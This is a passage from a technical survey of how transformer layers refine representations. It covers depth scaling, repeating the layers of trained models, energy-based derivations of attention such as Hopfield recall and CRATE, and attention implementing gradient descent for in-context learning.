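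Gupta and colleagues conclude the opposite, that models use more depth for harder tasks. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top-ranked prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The two findings are compatible because the groups measured different things. Gupta and colleagues recorded when an answer first becomes readable, and an easy answer can become readable early even though the remaining layers still run. Csordás and colleagues recorded which layers influence the rest of the computation, and found that this hardly depends on the problem.

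Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models use their additional layers for new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle layers of both models. The larger model seems to spread much the same computation over more, smaller steps.

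### Averaging errors or following a path

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and the middle layers by about 26 degrees each for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each middle layer turned it less on average, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers do not add new levels of abstraction. This leaves two possibilities: the layers take finer steps along a smooth path, or they act like an ensemble whose errors partly cancel.

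Depth should reduce the loss at different rates depending on whether layers average repeated estimates or take small steps along a smooth path. If each of ℓ layers estimates the whole transformation and contributes 1/ℓ of the result, its error is also scaled by 1/ℓ. Independent errors add up like a random walk, so the total error is √ℓ · 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. On a smooth path, each step of length 1/ℓ has an error of about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they add up to √ℓ · 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. If the layers formed a contraction, extra steps would reduce the loss far more.

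| What additional layers do | Loss due to limited depth | Effect of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Average independent errors | 1/ℓ | falls to a half |
| Take finer steps on a smooth path | 1/ℓ³ | falls to an eighth |
| Repeat a step that halves the error | 1/4^ℓ | from 1% to 0.01% |

Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study, splitting the loss into parts due to width, depth and data, plus a constant. The part due to depth fell as 1/ℓ^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. If the split is right and the models had finished learning, this is consistent with averaging and rules out the possibilities in the other two rows.

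The second condition is doubtful. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a network of 128 layers. The exponent was about 1 when the large network had independent weights in each layer, which gives a jagged path. When all its layers shared the same weights, which gives a smooth path, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to 3 at the end. But with sharply peaked target predictions, the exponent stayed near 1 even for the smooth path, because training was too slow to finish. Language models often have peaked targets, and their training usually stops before the loss has levelled off, so we can't tell from the exponent alone whether their paths are smooth or jagged.

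The directions of the corrections are more informative. Neighbouring corrections should point the same way on a smooth path, but the angle between them was large in the language models, as it was in the small networks that averaged. Liu and colleagues also allow that groups of layers may have different functions. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they disturbed the name of the tower in the input to Pythia-12B and restored one internal state at a time. Two groups of layers helped to recover "Seattle". The earlier group retrieves information about the tower, and the later one extracts the city. The layers within each group could still average, even though the groups work in sequence.

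### Trained layers stretch differences

A block that is a contraction would be safe to repeat, but trained blocks can stretch differences between states instead of shrinking them. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measures the largest factor by which each block's Jacobian stretches a small change in the state, relative to the growth of the state itself, in two small Pythia models. Over training, the average factor per block rose from about 2.1 to 10 in Pythia-70M and from 1.8 to 8.8 in Pythia-160M.

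The whole stack did not become correspondingly sensitive, because the direction that one block stretches most increasingly differs from the direction that the next block stretches most. In Pythia-160M, the logarithm of the whole stack's stretching fell from 52% to 22% of what perfectly aligned blocks would produce. The trained layers therefore depend on one another for stability, and a repeated block can lose this protection, as in the residual networks with shared weights.

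A map that strongly stretches some directions is not a contraction in the ordinary measure of distance, but it can still have an attracting fixed point. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) stretches one direction tenfold, but its spectral radius is 0, and applying it twice turns every vector into zero. Farid's measurements cover eight short prompts and do not include the spectral radius of each block, so they do not show what would happen if a block ran many times.

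### Repeating layers of a finished model

Researchers can test this directly by running some layers of a trained model more than once. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of Gemma 2 2B for every possible block of consecutive layers, running that block three times. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to, every variant did worse than the original model, and some fell almost to chance. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that six plain passes through a window of middle layers lowered average accuracy on 16 tasks by 17.71 points, to 37.89%.

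Smaller steps avoid most of this damage. If g(x) is the result of one pass through the chosen layers, Chen and colleagues repeat

x → x + (1/K)(g(x) − x)

One method is to repeat some of a model's layers K times and mix the result with the output of a single ordinary pass. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 57.14% to 59.79%. Of 45 combinations of model and test, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 stayed within 0.3 points and six got worse. The results depended heavily on which layers were repeated. In Qwen3-1.7B, repeating the middle four gained 0.55 points, repeating six lost 0.82, and repeating all 28 lost 27.73.

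Chen and colleagues explain the gains by treating a layer as one coarse step along a continuous path, which several smaller steps follow more accurately. Their own toy network counts against this explanation. Its error was 0.015 without repetition, 2.88 after two plain passes and 0.36 after two smaller steps. The smaller steps raised the error much less than plain repetition did, but they were still worse than the single large step, which the later layers had adapted to during training. K steps of size 1/K together move the state about as far as one ordinary pass, so the method does not test whether the state would settle if it went further. Chen and colleagues also tried standard methods for speeding up convergence to a fixed point, but none reliably did better, and they infer that the repeated layers are "not contractive in any useful sense".

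The gains are also small enough to need careful controls. Lys and colleagues averaged each pass with the earlier states, which raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on WinoGrande from 68.75% to 69.53%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. They chose the layers using WinoGrande itself, but the model also improved slightly on four of the five other tests. Random noise of the same size did not help, so the direction of the extra corrections seems to matter. The results for Llama 3 8B were mixed.

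In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) ran nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B twice, which adds about 25% to the compute per token. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 89.4% to 91.4%, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Accuracy hardly changed on the harder MATH-500. They also found that many loops improve the average probability of the correct next token only by making an overconfident model less certain, so a better score on that measure need not mean a better answer. When they trained models with the loop in place, it helped only the smallest one, which had 0.8 billion parameters.

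The most striking success came in 2024, when a developer who writes as dnhkng ran seven middle layers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model twice. The resulting model, *RYS XLarge*, took first place on a public leaderboard of open models. According to its model card, the score rose by 17.72% on multi-step reasoning puzzles and 8.16% on hard mathematics, but fell by 2.05% on following instructions. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, dnhkng (2026) reports that repeating a single layer had no effect and repeating too many did harm. The developer suspects that such a group of layers forms a circuit that works only as a whole. If so, the unit that can usefully be repeated is a sequence of different operations, and a single layer is not a refinement step. However, one selected success in one model is limited evidence. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, dnhkng scanned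 newer models to test whether the result was a fluke.

The best layers to repeat usually lie between about 40% and 60% of the way through the network. We would expect them to be later if the late layers were refining by feedback, whereas late layers that add nearly fixed corrections would tend to overshoot when repeated. *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) reports instead that duplicating the attention parts of the initial layers once or twice often helped. These experiments repeated attention without the feed-forward part, so another round of gathering context may be useful even where repeating a whole layer is not.

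The preferred depth for repetition changes when the model can learn which layers to repeat. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) trained models of 12 layers and about 200 million parameters in which each layer could run up to three, five or seven times. Training neither rewarded nor penalized additional passes. Early layers hardly repeated, while later layers repeated more, but only once the model had become reasonably good at predicting text. With up to three passes, the model predicted mathematical text better than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation, but did worse on commonsense questions, which depend more on stored knowledge. Late layers can therefore learn to use repetition well, even though they have not learned to do so in models trained without it.

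### Which layers refine, and why the stack need not settle

The first layer or two of a language model turn separate tokens into a representation that the other layers can use, rather than refining an estimate. The layers from there to about the middle mostly build features. Groups of them may improve the same feature together, which would explain why some can be deleted or, with care, run twice without much harm, but they also pass results to later tokens. Refinement is clearest in the second half, where many layers make small adjustments to one prediction. But they improve it mostly by adding to it, with little sign that they measure and correct the remaining error. The last layers make large changes again and cannot simply be swapped with the others.

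None of this requires a fixed point shared by all the layers, since training only rewards a good prediction after the last block. Even blocks that are all contractions need not bring the state to rest. Let block k move a number halfway towards k:

zₖ = ½(zₖ₋₁ + k).

Block k halves the distance between any two states and has its fixed point at k. Starting from 0, the state moves to 0.5, 1.25, 2.125 and 3.06, and its corrections grow from 0.5 towards 1. The fixed point moves one unit further with each block, and the state follows about one unit behind. Paths from two different starting points become nearly identical, but neither settles. Farid describes the forward pass as a system whose rule changes at each step and which runs for a small, fixed number of steps, so it has only finite-time counterparts of attractors.

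## Attention layers derived as steps that lower an energy

Gregor and LeCun derived a layer from an energy function, but their layer processes one vector at a time. A transformer layer also moves information between tokens, so an energy that explains it has to produce attention. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, found such an energy in the Hopfield network, an older model of memory that stores a set of patterns. Given a damaged or partial pattern, the network moves it towards the most similar stored pattern.

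### Attention as recall from a memory

Let k₁, …, k_N be the stored patterns and q the current state. Apart from a constant, the energy is

E(q) = ½‖q‖² − (1/b) log Σᵢ exp(b kᵢ·q).

The second term is roughly the largest dot product between q and any pattern, so the energy is low when q lines up with one of them. The first term keeps q from growing without limit. The number b sets how strongly the best match dominates the others.

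The derivative of the logarithm is an average of the patterns, weighted by a softmax:

∇E(q) = q − Σᵢ wᵢkᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(b kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(b kⱼ·q).

A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this from q. The two copies of q cancel, which leaves

q → Σᵢ wᵢkᵢ.

This is attention, with q as the query and the patterns as keys. The step never raises the energy, although a step this large could easily overshoot in general. The term with the logarithm is concave, so it lies below its tangent at the current q. Replacing the term with that tangent gives a function that equals E at the current q and lies above E everywhere else. This function has its exact minimum at Σwᵢkᵢ, so moving q there cannot raise E.

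With the patterns +1 and −1 on a line, the weighted average is tanh(bq), so the update is q → tanh(bq).

| Updates | State, b = 2 | Energy, b = 2 | State, b = 0.5 | Energy, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.408 | 0.50 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.352 | 0.24 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.338 | 0.12 | 0.504 |
| limit | 0.96 | 0.337 | 0 | 0.500 |

With b = 2, the state converges close to the nearer pattern but not exactly to it, because the other pattern keeps a little weight. With b = 0.5, the weights are so even that the state converges to the average of the two patterns from any starting point. The behavior changes as b rises past 1, because the slope of tanh(bq) at zero then exceeds 1 and the average is no longer an attractor.

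Ramsauer and colleagues prove that with many patterns there are three kinds of attracting fixed point: close to a single pattern, close to the average of a group of similar patterns, and close to the average of all patterns. In trained transformers, they find that heads in the first layers mostly average over all patterns, while heads in higher layers mostly average over groups. They also prove that a single update almost reaches the fixed point if the patterns are well separated. This suits a layer that runs only once, but means that this kind of recall involves little gradual refinement.

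The formula matches a real attention layer only loosely. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) limits the match to a single head with identity matrices for the projections. Real attention returns values, which come from a different learned matrix than the keys. A transformer also adds the result to the old state, which amounts to a gradient step on an energy without the term ½‖q‖². In the example with b = 2, the update becomes q → q + tanh(2q), and the state goes from 0.5 to 1.26, 2.25 and 3.25. The energy keeps falling but has no minimum, so the state keeps growing by about 1 per step.

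### CRATE: a layer designed from its objective

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, derived both parts of a layer from one objective. Their network, CRATE, is a vision transformer that classifies images. Its layers are meant to increase the sparse rate reduction,

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where Z is a matrix with one column per token. The coding rate R estimates how much storage the tokens need at a given precision ε. For N tokens with d entries each, it is

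R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ),

which is large when the tokens point in many different directions. Rᶜ adds up the coding rates of the tokens after projection onto several learned subspaces, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. The objective therefore favours tokens that are varied overall, compact within each subspace, and mostly zero.

The first half of the layer compresses: it takes a gradient step that should lower Rᶜ. The exact gradient requires inverting a large matrix that contains the dot products between all the projected tokens. Yu and colleagues approximate the inverse by letting each token respond mainly to tokens similar to it, with a softmax over the dot products as weights. With a step size κ and a constant c, this gives

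Z → (1 − κc)Z + κc · A(Z),

where A(Z) is attention with one head per subspace. Each head uses the same matrix for queries, keys and values.

The second half of the layer should make the tokens sparse without lowering R. Yu and colleagues assume a dictionary D with nearly orthogonal columns, since rewriting the tokens in terms of such a dictionary hardly changes their coding rate. They then take one step of ISTA. Because they also forbid negative entries, the shrinkage becomes a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero:

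Z → ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ).

This step replaces the feed-forward part. Every layer has its own subspaces and dictionary, and training adjusts them only to classify images correctly. With 22.8 million weights, CRATE reached 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary vision transformer of about the same size.

Each layer is meant to improve the objective, and Yu and colleagues tested this by measuring Rᶜ and the share of nonzero entries at each layer. Averaged over 1,000 images, both fell at most layers, and the decline was clearer after training than before.

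Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that CRATE's compression step can raise the coding rate. The layer computes Z + A(Z), without the shrinking factor 1 − κc. For a single number s, the coding rate is ½ log(1 + s²), and its gradient is s/(1 + s²), which is roughly s − s³ when s is small. From s = 0.5, a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers s to 0.46. Leaving out the shrinking factor amounts to keeping only the −s³ term, and the same step then raises s to 0.5125, which raises the coding rate. When Hu and colleagues ran 12 layers of the compression step alone on random tokens, the coding rate Rᶜ rose at every layer.

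Hu and colleagues then measured the whole objective in full CRATE models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. Before training, the objective fell over the first nine layers and then rose, which partly matches the design. They suspect that the ReLU does some of the compressing. But training raised the objective at nearly every layer, perhaps because strong compression discards information that the classifier needs.

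The two sets of measurements don't directly contradict each other, because Yu and colleagues left out R(Z) and used different images. Still, training for accuracy pulled CRATE's layers away from this objective, even though CRATE was built to optimize it. Hu and colleagues found that adding the objective to the training loss improved accuracy, so it may be a useful quantity even if the layers don't reliably optimize it.

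### One energy for the whole layer

A layer's two parts can also work against each other. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, looked for a single energy that falls when both have run. Their energy for attention is

E₁(Y) = −ΣᵢΣⱼ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ½Σᵢ‖yᵢ‖²,

where yᵢ is the vector of token i. The first term falls as tokens move closer together. Unlike the Hopfield energy, E₁ allows all the tokens to move at once, and a descent step on it again gives softmax attention. The feed-forward part, which they simplify to one matrix and a ReLU, gets a quadratic energy of its own. The ReLU acts as a constraint that returns the state to the nearest one without negative entries.

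Suppose attention lowers f(y) = ½y² and the feed-forward part then lowers g(y) = ½(y − 1)², each by moving the state y halfway to the minimum of its function. The sum f + g is smallest at y = 0.5. Starting from y = 4, three full layers move the state to 1.5, 0.875 and 0.72, and each layer lowers the sum. But the state converges to 0.667, and a layer that starts at exactly 0.5 moves the state to 0.625, which raises the sum. Smaller steps bring the limit closer to 0.5.

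Yang and colleagues prove more generally that a layer lowers the combined energy if its steps are small enough and the state is not already too close to the optimum. The weights must also be symmetric, so that token i matches token j exactly as well as j matches i. They leave the asymmetric weights of ordinary transformers as an open problem.

In tests of 12-layer models on two collections of film reviews, the energy fell on average from layer to layer, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. These models had symmetric weights by design, so the result does not carry over to ordinary transformers. Since the energy also fell with random weights, the decrease comes from the architecture and doesn't show that the model learned to optimize.

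### Designs from 2025 and 2026

In a language model, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. A single energy with a term for each pair would push both members of the pair, so it does not fit this one-way influence. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, avoid the problem by giving each token its own energy, which depends on the token's new state x while the states that entered the layer stay fixed. One gradient step on it is ordinary attention, provided that the key matrix doubles as the value matrix and the query matrix as the output matrix. Similar sharing turns the feed-forward part into a gradient step. (NRGPT, a 2025 design that they discuss, keeps a single energy that doesn't depend on earlier tokens in this way.)

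The sharing removes about half of the attention weights and a third of the feed-forward weights. Xu and colleagues found that sharing the attention weights made predictions only slightly worse in language models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Taking two gradient steps within each layer instead of one consistently helped, whereas running the same attention or feed-forward part twice helped little or not at all. Adding a third gradient step did not consistently improve the results further.

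Other groups keep the ordinary attention and feed-forward parts and change how the layer applies their outputs. Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026), in *YuriiFormer*, interpret the residual addition as gradient descent and replace it with Nesterov's method, a form of momentum. A second stream carries a velocity from layer to layer, and each part computes its correction at a point slightly ahead of the current state. In a 12-layer model, this reduced the validation loss on web text from 2.990 to 2.920.

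Gai, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, compared transformer layers modelled on several optimizers. Versions with momentum lowered the loss from 3.008 to between 2.934 and 2.941. A version modelled on Adam, which also rescales each coordinate, reached only 2.991, and one modelled on Muon did no better than the ordinary transformer. The extra stream that carries the momentum adds about 39 million weights, but on a dataset of simple stories, widening an ordinary model to the same size closed only about 40% of the gap between it and the momentum model.

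The comparison with optimizers has led to better architectures, but this does not show that ordinary layers were already performing gradient descent. A second stream could help for other reasons, such as carrying information past several layers. Zimin and colleagues treat optimization algorithms as analogies for design and do not expect the algorithms' guarantees to transfer.

### The symmetry test

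Plain gradient descent cannot spiral because its Jacobian is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. For the step h → h − η∇E(h), the Jacobian is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of E. The Hopfield recall update also has a symmetric Jacobian, b K(diag(w) − wwᵀ)Kᵀ, where K has the patterns as columns. One can check any trained network for this symmetry.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, and averaged each layer's Jacobian over 1,000 text samples. About 98% of the eigenvalues of these averages came in complex pairs. If each layer took a plain gradient step, its Jacobian would be symmetric for every sample. The average would then also be symmetric and have only real eigenvalues. These trained layers are therefore not plain gradient steps on an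 energy of the state they receive.

The 98% figure is weak evidence of how much the layers rotate the state. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) recounts that a random n × n matrix with Gaussian entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096, the width of Llama's residual stream, that is about 51, which leaves 98.8% complex. Adding the identity matrix shifts every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves the complex ones complex. A layer that adds a tiny random correction would therefore have the same high share of complex eigenvalues, even though it barely rotates the state.

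In a second, more informative measurement, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly with the 64 directions of its strongest output. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end, largely because a residual block's Jacobian includes the identity, which is symmetric and dominates when corrections are small. Without the identity, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. Training made OLMo's middle layers less symmetric, lowering the overlap of the full Jacobian from 0.95 to 0.65.

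Fernando and Guitchounts ran each token through the layers on its own. A single token always gets an attention weight of 1, whatever the query and key, so the softmax that the Hopfield energy explains has no effect. Their measurement therefore tests only the value and output matrices and the feed-forward part, and doesn't show whether attention over a long text behaves like recall.

### Replies to the test

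One reply is that the layer preconditions the gradient, multiplying it by a matrix P before the step. Zimin and colleagues interpret a layer's learned matrices this way. The Jacobian becomes I − ηPH, which need not be symmetric. If P is symmetric and positive definite, as is usual, PH has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P^½HP^½, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues are still real. Such preconditioning can therefore explain an asymmetric Jacobian but not complex eigenvalues.

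An update can have complex eigenvalues and still lower the energy if it multiplies the gradient by a matrix P that turns it by less than 90 degrees. For example, take E = ½‖h‖² in two dimensions, let P have the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and use a step size of 0.5. The update matrix then has eigenvalues 0.5 ± 0.5i, so the state spirals into the origin and its energy halves at every step. If P turns the gradient by exactly 90 degrees, the state moves sideways and the energy no longer falls, so a theory that allows any P does not predict descent.

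Momentum also produces spirals, but it needs a velocity as well as the state, and an ordinary transformer has no separate stream for the velocity. Some directions of the residual stream could store recent changes in other directions, though Fernando and Guitchounts did not look for this. If ordinary transformers already did this well, adding a separate velocity stream should have helped less than it did.

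Letting the energy change from layer to layer does not help by itself, since each layer would still have a symmetric Jacobian. Splitting a layer into two gradient steps, one for attention and one for the feed-forward part, helps a little. The Jacobian of the whole layer is then a product of two symmetric matrices, and such a product can be a rotation, just as two reflections in a row make a rotation. But this requires both steps to overshoot in some direction. If either step is small enough to avoid that, the eigenvalues are real. (The average over many samples could still have complex ones, because averaging preserves symmetry but not real eigenvalues, so this reply needs eigenvalues for single samples.)

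The energies of Xu and colleagues depend on the state that enters the layer, so the test does not apply to them. For a single token h, their attention energy is −(Ah)·x, where A is a learned matrix. One gradient step from x = h gives h + Ah, and A can have any eigenvalues. Any residual block that adds F(h) likewise takes one gradient step on the energy −F(h)·x. Saying that a layer takes one step on an energy of this kind therefore rules out no residual block. The claim is more informative when the energy stays fixed for several steps, and the benefit of a second gradient step over plain repetition is modest evidence for it in that case.

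### Why attention alone makes tokens alike

In Hopfield recall, the stored patterns stay where they are. In a transformer, the tokens serve as patterns for one another, and they all move. Place two tokens at +a and −a, and let each replace itself with its attention average over both, again with b = 2. The update is

a → a tanh(2a²).

Starting from a = 1, the tokens move to 0.96, 0.92 and 0.86 over the first three layers. They reach 0.43 after six layers and 0.007 after eight, and are less than a millionth from zero after nine. With fixed patterns, the same value of b kept the state at 0.96. Here each step brings the patterns closer together, which evens out the weights, so the next step closes a larger fraction of the remaining gap. The only attracting fixed point is where the tokens are identical.

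Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that this happens in general to stacks of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward parts, at the same accelerating rate. Geshkovski and colleagues, whose work Zimin and colleagues summarize, studied attention with identity matrices for queries, keys and values. They interpreted it as gradient ascent on Σᵢⱼ exp(xᵢ·xⱼ), a sum that grows as tokens align, and found that the tokens form clusters.

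A residual connection slows the collapse. Suppose attention weights all tokens equally, so that its output for every token is their mean. Without a residual connection, one layer would make the tokens identical. With one, the layer adds the mean to each token, which doubles the mean but leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. The differences therefore halve relative to the mean at each layer. After 12 layers they have shrunk by a factor of about 4,000, and the tokens are almost identical once they are normalized for the next layer.

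The value matrix can reverse this. If attention adds −½m instead of m, the mean halves, so the differences between tokens double relative to it. Zimin and colleagues don't claim that transformers consistently raise or lower one energy, because learned value matrices can attract tokens, repel them or do some of each. The feed-forward part can also separate tokens, because it works on each one individually and can stretch small differences. In CRATE's objective, the term R(Z) serves this purpose by favoring tokens that point in different directions.

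Yang and colleagues met the same problem in their trained models. The term ½Σ‖yᵢ‖² in their energy pulls every token towards zero, so they replaced it with one that pulls each token towards its own input. In the example with two tokens, we can do something similar by mixing each attention average half and half with the token's starting value:

a → ½ + ½ a tanh(2a²).

The tokens now settle at ±0.95 and stay apart however many layers follow. This is a simple form of input injection.

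## Attention layers that run gradient descent on the prompt

The energies in these designs measure the state of the tokens, but an attention layer can also lower a loss that the prompt defines. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, a language model can often handle the next case in the same way, although its weights do not change. This ability is called in-context learning. One explanation is that the layers fit a small model to the examples by gradient descent and then apply it to the new case.

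That explanation combines three claims: attention layers with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent, training on artificial tasks produces such weights, and pretrained language models work this way on ordinary text. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

### One layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a construction for linear regression. A prompt holds several examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, and a query x whose answer is missing. The model to fit is y = wx, and its loss is the squared error over the examples:

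L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

One gradient step of size η from w = 0 gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the query becomes

wx = η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, computes this kind of sum. It weights each value yᵢ by the dot product of the query x and the key xᵢ.

Each further step needs the error left by the previous one, so the layer also subtracts the new model's predictions from the stored answers. Each example's token then holds xᵢ and the remaining error yᵢ − wxᵢ. The query's token holds the negative of its prediction, and the output step flips the sign. A second layer with the same weights uses the remaining errors as its answers, and later layers repeat the process. The inputs stay in the residual stream, so this loop needs no separate input injection.

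If the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the rule is y = 2x and the right answer is 6. With η = 0.1, the first layer reaches w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1 and predicts 3. The errors on the two examples are now 1 and 2, half of the original answers, so the second layer adds 1.5 to the prediction and the third adds 0.75.

| Layers | Prediction, η = 0.1 | Prediction, η = 0.4 | Prediction, η = 0.5 |
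|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 12 | 26.25 |
| many | approaches 6 | alternates for ever | diverges |

The curvature of this loss is 1² + 2² = 5, and each layer multiplies the error in w by 1 − 5η. At η = 0.4 the factor is −1, so w alternates between 0 and 4. At η = 0.5 the factor is −1.5, so the error grows with each layer.

Each correction here depends on the error left by earlier layers. This feedback was hard to find in the late layers of language models.

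With only one layer, the gradient step η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x) can also be read as a sum of the known answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the two readings differ only when several layers work on the remaining errors.

### A step size learned in training

The network's weights contain η, so training fixes it for all later prompts. Suppose training sets η to 0.1 and the inputs then double, giving the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8). The curvature rises from 5 to 20, the factor becomes −1, and w alternates between 0 and 4. A prompt with four copies of each original example also has a curvature of 20, so w alternates in the same way. A network that runs gradient descent with a learned step size should therefore overshoot on larger inputs, and also on longer prompts if its attention sums over the examples.

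The 2022 experiments tested the first half of this prediction. Each prompt contained ten examples of a new random linear rule, with ten-dimensional inputs whose entries lay between −1 and 1. After training, the weights of a single linear attention layer matched the construction up to a rescaling. Averaging the learned and constructed weights left the loss unchanged, which is much stronger evidence than similar predictions alone. When the inputs came from a wider range, error rose sharply for both the layer and gradient descent with a step size tuned to the original range.

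Von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had run only once in training. It diverged quickly, and so did gradient descent when it used the step size that works best for a single step. When they multiplied every update by 0.75, both methods lowered the loss steadily for 50 passes.

Gradient descent is stable only when the step size η times the curvature stays below 2, which explains why such mild damping was enough. For ten random examples in ten dimensions, the best size for a single step is on average about half the reciprocal of the average curvature. The steepest direction is typically about three times as curved as the average, so the product there is about 1.6. For a minority of prompts the product exceeds 2, and their growing errors soon dominate the average loss. Damping by a factor of 0.75 lowers the typical product to about 1.2.

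In the construction, the weights contain η divided by the number of training examples, so giving the layer four times as many examples would make the step four times too large. The experiments did not lengthen a trained layer's prompts to test this. The prediction is clear for linear attention but much weaker for ordinary transformers, because softmax attention weights sum to one however long the prompt is, and layer normalization standardizes the size of the inputs.

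### Deeper networks improve on plain descent

Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++ described them well. Besides updating the answers, each layer changes the inputs:

xⱼ → (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ,

where the columns of X are the inputs. This shrinks them most in the steepest directions. If the curvatures are 1 and 0.1 and γ is 0.5, they become 0.25 and 0.09, so the steepest direction is less than three times as curved as the flattest, instead of ten times. One step size then suits both directions better.

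A two-layer looped network matched GD++ almost exactly. A five-layer network with separate weights needed its own η and γ for every layer. Its predictions also matched GD++, but averaging its weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so the evidence that it implements GD++ is weaker. To stabilize training in the deeper networks, von Oswald and colleagues clipped token values to between −10 and 10 after every layer. With softmax and layer normalization, the networks still resembled the construction, but less closely.

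### Learning the algorithm from next-step prediction

All these networks trained on regression prompts, which reward learning from examples directly. Language models train only to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore looked for the same algorithm in transformers trained to continue sequences of vectors. In the simplest task, each sequence followed

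sₜ₊₁ = Wsₜ + noise,

where W was a random orthogonal matrix, which in two dimensions is a rotation or a reflection. Every sequence had a new W, so memorizing one was useless. The network had to estimate W from the steps it had seen, and the natural estimate is the matrix Φ that minimizes Σᵢ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖². Other tasks hid part of the state or made the dynamics nonlinear.

The paper calls the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it, here the regression loss. Whether such a procedure could be dangerous is a separate question.

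Stacking the 2022 layers works less well here because a token cannot see later tokens. The remaining error stored at an early example then comes from a model fitted only to the data up to that point. Von Oswald and colleagues derived another route from the least-squares prediction for the current vector s:

(Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s,

where 1/λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. Most layers gradually approximate the inverse matrix applied to s, and a final layer takes one gradient step. In the example with the query 3, and with the constant left out, the inverse turns 3 into 3/5 = 0.6, and the final layer multiplies this by 2 + 8 = 10 to get 6. With a step of 0.1, the approximations are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, so the predictions are again 3, 4.5 and 5.25.

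The evidence that trained networks do this was clearest in the smallest ones. When the researchers supplied each vector together with its predecessor, a single linear attention layer learned one gradient step almost exactly, including a starting value for Φ. In deeper linear networks, 16 numbers per head could replace 3,200 weights with almost no loss of accuracy. The resulting formula was hard to interpret, so the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple readouts of a layer's state. The probes recovered both the next vector and the product of the inverse matrix and s more accurately in deeper layers.

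The researchers then examined standard transformers with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and layer normalization. The first attention layer copied the previous vector into each token, which created the pairs that a regression needs. In tasks with enough dimensions, the researchers could replace any later softmax layer with a linear one trained to imitate it, with little loss in performance. As the context grew, networks with three and seven attention layers improved almost exactly as three and seven steps of the derived algorithm did. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for the best performance, not to resemble the networks.

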